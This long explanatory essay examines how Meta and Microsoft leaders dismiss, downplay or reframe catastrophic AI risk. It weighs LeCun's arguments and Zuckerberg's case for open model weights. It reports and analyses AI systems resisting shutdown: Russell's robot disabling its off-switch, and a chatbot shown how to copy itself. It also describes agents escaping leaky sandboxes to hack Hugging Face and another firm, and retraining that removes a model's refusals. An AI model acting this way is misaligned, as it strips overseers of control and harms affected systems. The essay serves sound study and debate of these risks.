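# How Meta and Microsoft leaders reject, play down or reframe catastrophic AI risk

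## Who speaks for Meta and Microsoft on AI risk

Meta and Microsoft both want to build AI more capable than any person. Many researchers, including some who work at AI companies, have warned that such systems could cause mass deaths or escape human control. Leaders at Meta and Microsoft have responded to these warnings often since 2023, and they disagree with one another. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, called the danger absurd. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, treats it mainly as a question of who holds power. At Microsoft, Mustafa Suleyman wants firm limits on AI but rejects talk of doom, while Satya Nadella, the chief executive, tends to bring the subject back to economic growth. Several of their colleagues have given warnings of their own.

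### The claim they are answering

A system that outdoes people at planning, science and hacking would be a powerful tool for anyone who wanted to do harm, and hard to stop if it went wrong by itself. It could give someone with no training in biology expert help in making a pathogen, or help a small group break into the computers that run a power grid. It could also escape human control, because companies train these systems on data and feedback instead of writing out their rules, and so cannot fully predict what they will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned the wrong goal,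 and nobody could have told from its earlier behaviour. That mistake was harmless, but the fear is that a system could make the same kind of mistake when it can plan for weeks, recognise when people are testing it, copy itself to other computers and outwit anyone who tries to correct it.

For loss of control to happen, Bengio and colleagues write, an AI system would need the skills to undermine control and a tendency to use them against people's intentions. Much would also depend on where people had deployed the system and what it could access from there. Much of the disagreement between company leaders and their critics is over which of these conditions will not be met. Experts disagree too. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that the evidence was still too thin to settle how today's abilities and tendencies would translate into future risk. In October, *Assessing the Empirical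 Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rated the plausibility of such scenarios as weak, but recommended continued monitoring of the abilities that would make them possible. Company leaders who doubt the danger therefore have some expert support, but they still need to give reasons for their doubt.

### What the words mean

A catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, such as mass deaths or the loss of critical infrastructure. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. An executive can worry seriously about a cyberattack on hospitals and power stations and still think extinction is a fantasy, so it matters which risk a speaker is denying.

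A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text; companies now usually train it further to reason, use software tools and act. People call it an agent when it carries out long tasks by itself. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Definitions of AGI differ, and the choice of definition has had commercial consequences. Until late 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own, as Axios reported in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in most or all fields. One possible route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an AI helps to build a better one. "Humanist superintelligence" is Suleyman's name for very capable AI that stays bounded and subordinate to people.

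Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes nearly the same wording from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues' definition also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both AI systems actively undermining control and people passively giving it up, for instance by handing over one decision after another until they cannot take them back. A leader who scoffs at robot uprisings has not yet addressed this gradual loss of control.

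Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals it should, but people disagree about which goals those are. Zuckerberg complains in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he signed on 10 August 2026, that most labs use alignment to enforce one central set of values. He defines it instead as helping each person achieve their own goals, within legal and safety limits. Someone could agree with all of that and still worry that nobody knows how to make a very capable agent do it reliably. Containment means limiting what an AI system can reach and do, whatever its goals. Suleyman uses the word more broadly in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, to mean society's control of a technology.

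Companies use three more terms when they discuss releasing a model. A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and alter its learned numbers, even if its training data and code stay private. A safety framework is a company's published rules for how it will test its strongest models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. Uplift is the help a model gives someone attempting harm, beyond what they could get without it.

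### The speakers and their posts

| Speaker | Company | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Co-founder and chief executive | Since 2004 |
| Yann LeCun | Meta | Founding director of the FAIR research lab, then chief AI scientist | 2013 to the end of 2025 |
| Alexandr Wang | Meta | Chief AI officer | Since mid-2025 |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | Chief executive; also chairman since 2021 | Since 2014 |
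| Brad Smith | Microsoft | President; also vice chair since 2021 | Since 2015 |
| Kevin Scott | Microsoft | Chief technology officer | Since 2017 |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | Chief scientific officer | Since 2020 |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Microsoft | Chief executive of Microsoft AI | Since March 2024 |

Of the people on this list, Zuckerberg is the most able to commit his company to what he says, because he controls Meta as its founder. He has begun to qualify that control, announcing in the August essay that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them.

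LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his part in developing modern AI. He spent five years running FAIR and seven as Meta's chief AI scientist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. On 19 November 2025 he told colleagues in a memo that he would leave at the end of the year, as Bloomberg reported in *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). A month later his new company, AMI Labs, was in talks to raise money at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion, Smith (2025) wrote in Fortune. Since the start of 2026 LeCun has spoken as the founder of another firm, though Meta planned a partnership with it. Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, joined Meta in 2025 to lead its work on superintelligence.

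Suleyman's job at Microsoft has changed, though his title has not. He had co-founded two AI companies, DeepMind and Inflection, before joining. *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* (Nadella, 2024) announced his hiring to staff on 19 March 2024. In November 2025 he took charge of a new superintelligence team. In March 2026, GeekWire reported, Nadella gave the Copilot products to another executive and left Suleyman with the most advanced models. He therefore made his early statements at Microsoft while running a consumer assistant, and his recent ones while responsible for building the kind of system the warnings are about.

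Smith, a lawyer, is Microsoft's main spokesman to governments. Scott and Horvitz are its senior technical figures, and both signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

### The dispute of 2026

AI agents became much more capable in 2026, and some of them did damage. Suleyman said in an interview with Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that models that struggled a few years ago to write one coherent sentence can now write flawless code and breach systems. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face over the summer, and that a Meta model hacked another company only days before Zuckerberg published his essay. In September a researcher,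 Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and the heads of the companies disagreed publicly over whether to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed common standards to limit the pace and offered independent evaluators permanent access to his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators similar access. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia opposed an industry-wide slowdown. He said a company that finds a product unsafe should pause and fix it, but otherwise firms should "run as fast as they can". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, judged Zuckerberg's position closer to Huang's. Suleyman called on the labs to coordinate and to disclose their models' abilities to responsible outsiders, but would not say whether Microsoft would join a pact.

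### Rejecting, playing down and reframing

LeCun rejected the risk as false in June 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, telling the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". Anyone who takes this position needs to explain why AI cannot threaten humanity, which is hard to show.

Leaders who play the risk down grant that something could go wrong but treat it as far off, or as a problem that companies will solve in the normal course of business. On 15 September 2026 Zuckerberg wrote on social media that people will not want agents that are misaligned with them, so labs have a strong incentive to make their models more aligned. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns, without asking anyone else to do the same. This argument is strongest for faults that customers notice, and weaker for faults that appear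 only after release or in a model that a lab keeps for its own use.

Reframing means agreeing that AI is dangerous but naming a different danger. Zuckerberg's August essay is the clearest case. He warns about superintelligence controlled by one lab or government, or answerable only to itself, and his remedy is to give it to everyone. Suleyman reframes the risk differently, writing in September 2026 that trying to develop conscious AI would be "catastrophic" for humanity, according to CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings*. These dangers may well be real, but a reframing answers the original warning only if dealing with the new danger would also deal with the old one, which has to be argued separately.

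"Dismissive" fairly describes only some of these statements, and a single interview can contain both kinds. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 10%. Suleyman told Herrera that this was "not really a helpful frame", dismissing the estimate without disputing it. But he went on to say that the industry does not sufficiently agree that technology exists to serve humanity, and that "we don't want to create something that we can't control".

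Zuckerberg's essay is similarly mixed. He is surprised that so much talk among AI developers is "filled with doom", and Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) treated the whole essay as an argument that the common fears are overblown. But he grants that AI might gain enough power to endanger humanity. He describes how a self-improving system running on a fraction of the world's computers could make itself so efficient that it commands more effective computing power than everyone else combined, which suggests he doesn't find the danger absurd.

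Some speakers do not dismiss the risk at all. Wang wrote on 22 November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). In June, Horvitz had spoken of a narrowing window in which to understand AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Researchers warn advanced AI agents are quietly creating a knowledge gap*). Nadella said in September that superintelligence must stay under human control (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). His position is harder to classify. He did not dismiss the risk, but he committed himself to little, since hardly anyone in the industry argues for the opposite.

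The same speaker's position can also shift within a year. In November 2025 Suleyman told Axios that Microsoft was pursuing recursive self-improvement, "and we should", and described himself and his colleagues as accelerationists who nonetheless accept constraints. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reported that by November 2026 he was calling AI that improves AI a dangerous capability. The two remarks do not flatly contradict each other, but quoting only one of them, without its date, would misrepresent his position.

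## Yann LeCun's argument that language models cannot become dangerous

Yann LeCun has argued against the idea of an AI catastrophe in more technical detail than any other leader at Meta or Microsoft. He thinks language models are too limited to threaten humanity. He expects more capable kinds of AI to replace them, but says these will not want to dominate anyone, because intelligence does not lead to ambition. He trusts engineers to make them safe gradually, as they did with jet engines.

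LeCun's views on language models get the most attention, but they cannot by themselves show that AI will never be dangerous. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard on 28 March 2024, LeCun (2024) wrote that machines would without question eventually surpass human intelligence in every domain, and that people should welcome it. If he is right about language models, the danger is further off, but whether it ever arrives depends on whether his claims about motives and engineering are also right.

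### What text prediction leaves out

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. LeCun thinks this is a poor substitute for thought. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that when people imagine a water bottle turned on its side, they use a mental picture that has nothing to do with words. He also said that people plan what to say before they say it. He listed four abilities that intelligent beings share: understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. He said language models either lack these abilities or have them only in a very primitive form.

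LeCun also points out in his Harvard slides that a language model does the same fixed amount of computation for each token, whether the question is easy or hard, while a person can think about a hard question for a week. Developers have since partly worked around this by training models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, so a harder question gets more tokens and therefore more computation.

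LeCun traces the missing abilities to the training data. By his figures, a large model in 2024 learned from about 10¹³ tokens of text at two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. Someone reading for eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read it all. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about ten bytes a second. On these figures, the child has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much data as the model.

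Fridman objected that text is already a compressed record of what people have observed, so a byte of text may contain as much information as many bytes of visual data. LeCun replied that language only approximately describes what people perceive, and that intelligence has to be grounded in some reality, even a simulated one. He granted that philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether intelligence needs this grounding.

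The figures are also uncertain. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* cites an estimate of the optic nerve's capacity that is ten times lower, which would leave the child with only five or six times as much data as the model. It adds that the real information content is probably orders of magnitude lower still. A further factor of ten would leave the child with less data than the model. People born blind are also a problem for the argument, since they grow up just as intelligent without any of this visual data.

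The comparison may still help explain why a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice and machines cannot, an example LeCun often uses. It is much less relevant to whether language models could become dangerous. Computer code and scientific papers consist largely of text, so a model could become expert at breaking into a power company's network without learning to load a dishwasher. To rule that out, LeCun would have to show that a model trained mainly on text cannot learn to reason and plan even about text.

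LeCun's account of what language models can do has changed. In the 2024 slides he listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of software tools among the things they are not good for. At the VivaTech conference in 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he acknowledged that they were superhuman at translation and some coding, though he still saw no path through them to human-level intelligence. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that today's AI merely reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. These are large exceptions, because both fields demand long chains of reasoning and software development is the skill an AI would most need to attack other computers or escape its own.

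### The error formula

The Harvard slides also contain a short mathematical argument that language models are "doomed". Suppose that each new token has a probability e of taking the model outside the set of correct answers. Suppose too that these errors are independent of one another, and that the model can never get back. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

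which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. Take an answer of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. If e is 1%, the chance that the whole answer is correct is about 0.004%. If e is 0.01%, the chance is about 90%. The second model seems reliable, but an agent on a long job may produce 100,000 tokens, and over that length its chance falls to about 0.005%. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign. If he were right, it would be reassuring in one respect, because a model that always went astray could not carry out a long attack.

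The algebra is correct, but the assumptions are doubtful. LeCun told Fridman that independence is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) points out in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a version of the slide with the words "assuming independence of errors". In practice, some tokens are much easier to predict than others. For example, when Sawtell-Rickson gave one of Meta's Llama models the words "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of", it named the right company. If only ten tokens in a 1,000-token answer involve a real decision, and the model gets each of those wrong 1% of the time, the whole answer will be right about 90% of the time.

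The assumption that a model can never recover matters even more. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether the assumption holds in systems that use a verifier to check their work. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token but, once it is wrong, has a 10% chance of recovering at each later token. As the answer grows longer, the chance that the model is on track levels off at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%.

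A coding agent works somewhat like this when it runs its program, reads the error message and tries again. It needs a signal that it has made a mistake, such as a failed test, and a false sentence in an essay often produces no such signal. So the formula may describe some of the confident errors that language models still make. But it does not show that they cannot complete long tasks, which agents were doing by 2026.

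On the same slide, LeCun calls language models "not controllable", and he has kept to that view. At Brown University in April 2026, he said that choosing actions without being able to predict their consequences might be dangerous (Brown University, 2026). A podcast description reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation says he calls language models intrinsically unsafe. His position, then, is that nobody can fully control these models, but that this matters little because they are weak. If they turn out to be more capable than he thinks, the lack of control he describes would be a reason to worry about them.

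LeCun does not draw that conclusion. In Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune language models (adjust them with further training) so that they do not give dangerous answers. This is hard to reconcile with the Harvard slides, which call for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

### Intelligence without ambition

In September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in the history of primates. As a counterexample, they pointed to female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. They argued that animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI has not been through, so AI will have whatever goals people give it. They did expect AI to bring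 new weapons, lost jobs and perhaps greater inequality, and thought all of these more worrying than a robot takeover.

This is a good answer to *The Terminator*, but it does not address instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, because it can achieve little without resources and nothing once it is off. Several researchers raised this argument in the comments when LeCun shared the article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces those comments.

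The computer scientist Stuart Russell offered a toy model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the reward is 1 and the chance of being switched off is p, the robot can expect a reward of 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. It therefore presses the button whenever p is above zero, without needing any hatred, fear or love of power.

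LeCun replied that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a powerful machine with open-ended goals and no safeguards. A safeguard is easy to add to the toy model. If the robot receives a penalty c for disabling the person, pressing the button is worth only 1 − c, so the robot leaves the person alone as long as c is larger than p. But it is hard to cover every case. Zador said that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put a forcefield around its off switch. The penalty would not apply to that plan, and people would end up with a robot they could not turn off, which Russell said he also wanted to avoid. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many such caveats for anyone to write each of them into an objective.

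LeCun also said that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of delivering coffee, but not of another commenter's example, making as much money as possible on the stock market. He said that any machine is vulnerable to physical attack, but this is a weaker defence against software that can copy itself to other computers. He also said that a second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power. The second machine would help only if its makers had got its goals right, which is the problem it is meant to solve.

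To show that people change an objective when they see it doing harm, LeCun mentioned that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell said this proved his own point, because a system connected to billions of people had been running on the wrong objective. LeCun found the episode unremarkable, because societies constantly correct their laws and incentives in the same way.

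By then the two men agreed on more than their tone suggested. LeCun accepted that nobody can foresee all the effects of a fixed objective, and that people must therefore be able to update it. But he doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had an objective its builders could no longer change.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, tried to sum up the disagreement by suggesting that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing misaligned goals, while Russell was not. LeCun gave no figure of his own in the exchange. Even a 0.1% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million.

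In 2019, Bengio thought success was uncertain but reasonable to hope for. By October 2025, he was warning that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could cause human extinction within ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*).

Russell's toy model proves less about real systems than he sometimes implied. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, a later commentator often sided with Russell and Bengio but found confusion throughout the thread. LeCun also had a fair point in 2019 when he said that almost no AI system was autonomous, because developers trained it towards an objective beforehand and it then carried out its task. That is less true of today's agents, which choose many of their own intermediate steps.

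Hinton now believes that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise it needs to survive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) is sceptical of an experiment he cited. The researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then showed it an email saying the company would shut it down because the company had dropped that aim. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself to another server. The experiment is poor evidence of a survival instinct, so LeCun can reasonably discount it on that score. The chatbot was more like Russell's coffee robot, because it had a single overriding goal and an obvious way to protect it.

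### Objectives with guardrails

LeCun said in the 2019 exchange that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine driven by an objective. Three years later he published one. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a machine that chooses its actions by imagining their consequences. It works in a loop:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, s[0].
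2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on.
3. A world model predicts the state that each action would lead to, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. A cost module gives each predicted state a score for "discomfort" and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the plan to bring the total down, and repeats the prediction and scoring until it finds a plan with a low cost.
6. The machine carries out the first action or two, looks at the world again and starts over.

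Control engineers have long used this method, which they call model-predictive control. LeCun's version differs mainly in that the machine learns its world model, and part of its cost function, from experience. A short-term memory stores past and predicted states, and a module called the configurator sets up all the other modules for the task at hand.

The world model is the hardest part to build. LeCun told Fridman that his colleagues had spent about ten years trying to train systems to predict video directly, and had failed. If a camera pans around a room, no system can predict the texture of carpet that is not yet in view. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts its input into an abstract summary and predicts only the summary of what comes next, so it can leave out the carpet's texture and still predict where the walls are. LeCun hopes that a machine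 could learn common sense this way by observing the world, much as infants learn that unsupported objects fall.

LeCun's design handles safety in the cost module, which adds two terms: C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). The intrinsic cost, IC, is hard-wired. The trainable cost, TC, learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. In the Harvard slides, LeCun adds "guardrail" terms to the objective. The machine cannot change them, and they apply to every step of every plan. In his example of a trip from New York University to Paris, the machine breaks the journey into successively smaller goals, from getting to the airport to finding a taxi to walking down to the street, and the guardrails apply at each level. A plan that violates a guardrail has too high a cost, so the machine does not choose it.

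LeCun's design is attractive because the machine would check every plan against its rules before acting. Developers of language models instead train them on examples of good behaviour and hope that this behaviour carries over to new situations.

But the check depends on how accurately the machine represents the world. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* points out that all the modules except the actor and the intrinsic cost are neural networks that learn from data. A rule against hurting people therefore protects them only if those networks recognise injuries, including in situations they weren't trained on.

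*LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts that the design might lead to controllable AI, but only if researchers first solve the hard problem of how to write the rule LeCun calls the intrinsic cost. For example, LeCun proposes that a machine might feel good when it perceives joy in people nearby, which would give it something like empathy. But a machine rewarded for visible joy has a reason to produce smiling faces by whatever means is easiest.

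The 2022 paper is also in tension with the argument LeCun and Zador made in 2019 that machines would lack a survival instinct. In the paper, LeCun suggests that robots should have hard-wired equivalents of pain, hunger and "instinctive fears". That is sensible for a robot that should stay out of fires, but people would then be building in some drive for self-preservation and relying on the guardrails to control it.

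In 2019 LeCun had also stressed that people could rewrite a machine's objective whenever it caused harm. But the paper requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable, even from outside, to keep the machine from drifting towards bad behaviour. The trainable cost leaves some room for correction, but a mistake in the intrinsic cost would be difficult to fix, and LeCun had thought nobody would create that situation by accident.

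Russell's objection applies more directly to this design than to a language model. He was worried about machines that search for the actions that best satisfy a fixed objective, which LeCun's machine is designed to do. As its world model improves, it will find more plans, including ones its designers never thought to forbid. For now, LeCun is comparing existing language models with a system that he expected would take many years to build. He called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and left open how it would learn to break a complex task into steps.

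### Learning from crashes

LeCun replies that engineers will solve problems like these along the way. In the 2019 exchange, he expected mistakes and observed that early jetliners had lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts. In June 2023, he compared AI safety to making turbojets safe in the 1930s, according to Tech Newsday's *AI godfather refute fears of AI world dominance* (2023). In Seoul in October 2026, he said that developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards. He added that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear and rule humanity.

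LeCun said in 2019 that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for a truly autonomous machine, the debate was like "arguing about the sex of angels". This argument has considerable merit. Safety research goes better with real systems to study, and nobody could have made jet engines safe by pure thought before anyone had built one.

But aviation became safe under favourable conditions. Crashes were obvious, their damage was limited, and investigators had time to find the cause before the next design flew. Bengio questioned whether AI would develop under similar conditions. He wrote in the same thread that as systems become more powerful, they can exploit gaps in their objectives more easily and do more damage, which leaves less time to notice and react. LeCun's claim that progress is gradual is meant to answer this worry, but it does so only if progress stays slow enough for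 people to find and fix faults. An AI that helps to build its successor could shorten the time available.

LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 were "totally preventable". He said the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were doing what people had asked of them. They should have been in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), he said, "but the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

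Much of LeCun's account is plausible, and it supports the comparison with jets, since better sandboxes are an ordinary engineering fix. But it weakens his 2019 argument, in which he compared a dangerous AI to a car without brakes and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave them out. By his description, one of the world's leading AI companies has since built very bad safeguards. The incident also fits Russell's argument if the agents were only doing what people had asked, because Russell never supposed that a machine would need malice to do harm.

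### From "preposterously ridiculous" to "zero concerns"

LeCun's conclusion has barely changed since 2023, though he has changed jobs. He made his "preposterously ridiculous" remark to the BBC at a Meta event in Paris, and *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported it on 15 June 2023. Asked whether AI would take over the world, he said no, "this is a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*.

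On 22 June LeCun took part in the Munk Debate in Toronto on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) lists him and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute against the motion, and Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark for it. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* records that 67% of the audience supported the motion in the opening vote.

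In October 2024, while LeCun was still at Meta, the Wall Street Journal asked him whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity. He called the idea "complete B.S.", TechSpot reported. Seven months earlier he had written that machines would eventually surpass people in everything, so his answer, taken literally, goes further than his own view. He expects such machines to be built but does not think they will be a threat.

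LeCun left Meta as the company was moving towards more powerful language models, a technology he considers a dead end. His company AMI Labs works on world models, and Meta has not invested in it, Smith wrote. LeCun is its executive chairman, so he now has a commercial interest in the claim that language models will disappoint. But he made that claim before the company existed, in the 2022 paper and the Harvard slides, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He has also said that he had no technical influence on Llama, Meta's family of language models, according to the podcast description that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, so he was not describing models he had built himself.

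In 2026 LeCun has increasingly argued that the warnings themselves do harm. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (May 2026) quotes him calling talk of extinction "extremely destructive". He said that a small proportion of high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and then wipe out humanity. This may be true and is a reason to speak carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the warnings are correct.

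In the Fortune interview of 1 October, LeCun called Dario Amodei "completely deluded" and said that people working on AI safety usually have an agenda. In the headline, "zero concerns" refers to human extinction, but in Forlini's text it refers to the rogue-agent incidents, and LeCun is not worried "at all" about extinction. He has usually expressed his confidence with phrases like these, which are harder to check than a probability.

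In the same podcast, LeCun predicted that the AI industry would recognise by early 2027 that it needs to move beyond language models.

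## Meta's safety argument for releasing model weights

In the same years that Yann LeCun offered reassurance based on how AI systems work, Mark Zuckerberg offered reassurance based on who should have them. In an open letter of 23 July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argued that releasing the weights of Meta's language models would make the world safer than keeping them secret. He still defends open release, but Meta has since stopped releasing model weights, then resumed, and by October 2026 it was withholding those of its strongest model.

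### What a company gives up when it releases weights

When Meta releases a model's weights, anyone can download the numbers the model learned in training. Zuckerberg calls this open source, a term many programmers reserve for projects that publish much more.

Even a very large model is small enough to copy. In October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 816 gigabytes and fit on a one-terabyte drive. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model can run entirely on two high-end desktop Macs.

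When people use a closed model, their requests go to the developer's computers. The developer can refuse a request, look for signs of misuse, ban an account, fix a fault for everyone or switch the model off. It can do none of this when someone runs a copy on their own machine. It can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it, and anyone who wants the old version for its flaws will keep it.

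In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights online. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies or links, but people kept sharing the weights.

Safety training doesn't solve the problem, because users can retrain the model. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public. On the day of the release, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for training it further, on examples or by rewarding good outputs. Most people will use these tools to adapt the model to their own work, but someone could use the same methods to make it stop refusing dangerous requests.

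Supporters of open weights value the same permanence. A hospital that builds its software on a model whose weights it has downloaded can keep using that model without depending on the developer, who could raise the price of a closed model, change it or cut off access.

Since a company can release a model later but can never take it back, there is a case for waiting when nobody knows how dangerous the model is. Suppose that another month of testing would cost b in lost benefits, and has a probability q of revealing a danger that would otherwise cause harm H. The month is worth it if

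qH > b

If q is one in a thousand, H has to be more than a thousand times b, the benefits of a month's use. Bad advice from a chatbot would rarely be that harmful, but a pandemic easily could be. Zuckerberg would probably reply that b is larger than it looks. In the essay Meta published in August 2026, he wrote that slowing American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at significant risk.

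### The July 2024 letter

Zuckerberg published the letter on the day Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights and was competitive with the best closed models. He began by describing how Linux, a free operating system, had overtaken the closed versions of Unix, and predicted that open AI models would overtake closed ones too.

He then divided the dangers of AI into unintentional harm, which the people running a model did not want, and intentional harm, which people set out to cause. Unintentional harm ranges from bad medical advice to a system that copies itself or pursues some goal at humanity's expense.

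In 2024, Zuckerberg argued that open models should be much safer against unintentional harm because more people can examine them, and he pointed to the security record of open-source software. He counted most of the truly catastrophic scenarios as unintentional harm and called them science fiction, so this argument was also his answer to the fear of losing control of AI.

Open weights let outside researchers run experiments they cannot run on a closed model, such as retraining it or tracing an answer through its internal calculations. But the comparison with open software is loose, because nobody can read a model's billions of learned numbers the way a programmer reads a line of Linux. Open software also becomes safer because users install the corrected version. That works for a model that gives bad medical advice, since nobody wants bad advice. But for a model that might copy itself to other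 computers, public scrutiny begins only after the weights are released. A company could get some of the same scrutiny earlier by inviting outside researchers to test the model before release.

Zuckerberg argued that because models learn from public information, the first question about intentional harm is whether a model helps an attacker more than a web search would. He accepted that individuals might one day use AI to devise entirely new harms. He argued that safety would then depend on the balance of power, and that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep small attackers in check. He said Meta already protected its social networks this way, by using its AI systems to catch people with weaker ones.

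The difference in computing power is large. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its weights for each token. At one byte per weight, a Mac that reads 1.2 terabytes a second from memory can read those weights about 29 times a second, so a pair of Macs might generate a few dozen tokens a second. A government or a large company could run thousands of copies at once.

But more computing power does not protect equally well against every threat. It works well against spam, where a filter that stops 99% is good enough, but an attacker needs only one way into a computer system. Suppose that a system has 1,000 flaws, the defender repairs 990 of them, and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each of the remaining ten. The attacker has about a 10% chance of getting in. If 100 such attackers try independently, at least one will almost certainly succeed. These figures are invented, and the real odds could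 be much better for the defender, because the flaws that a strong defender misses may be too obscure for anyone else to find.

Defending against a pathogen also means manufacturing a vaccine and getting it to people, which takes more than computing power. Zuckerberg seems to recognise this. In August 2026 he proposed that governments limit the production and distribution of harmful materials and speed up the approval of new treatments.

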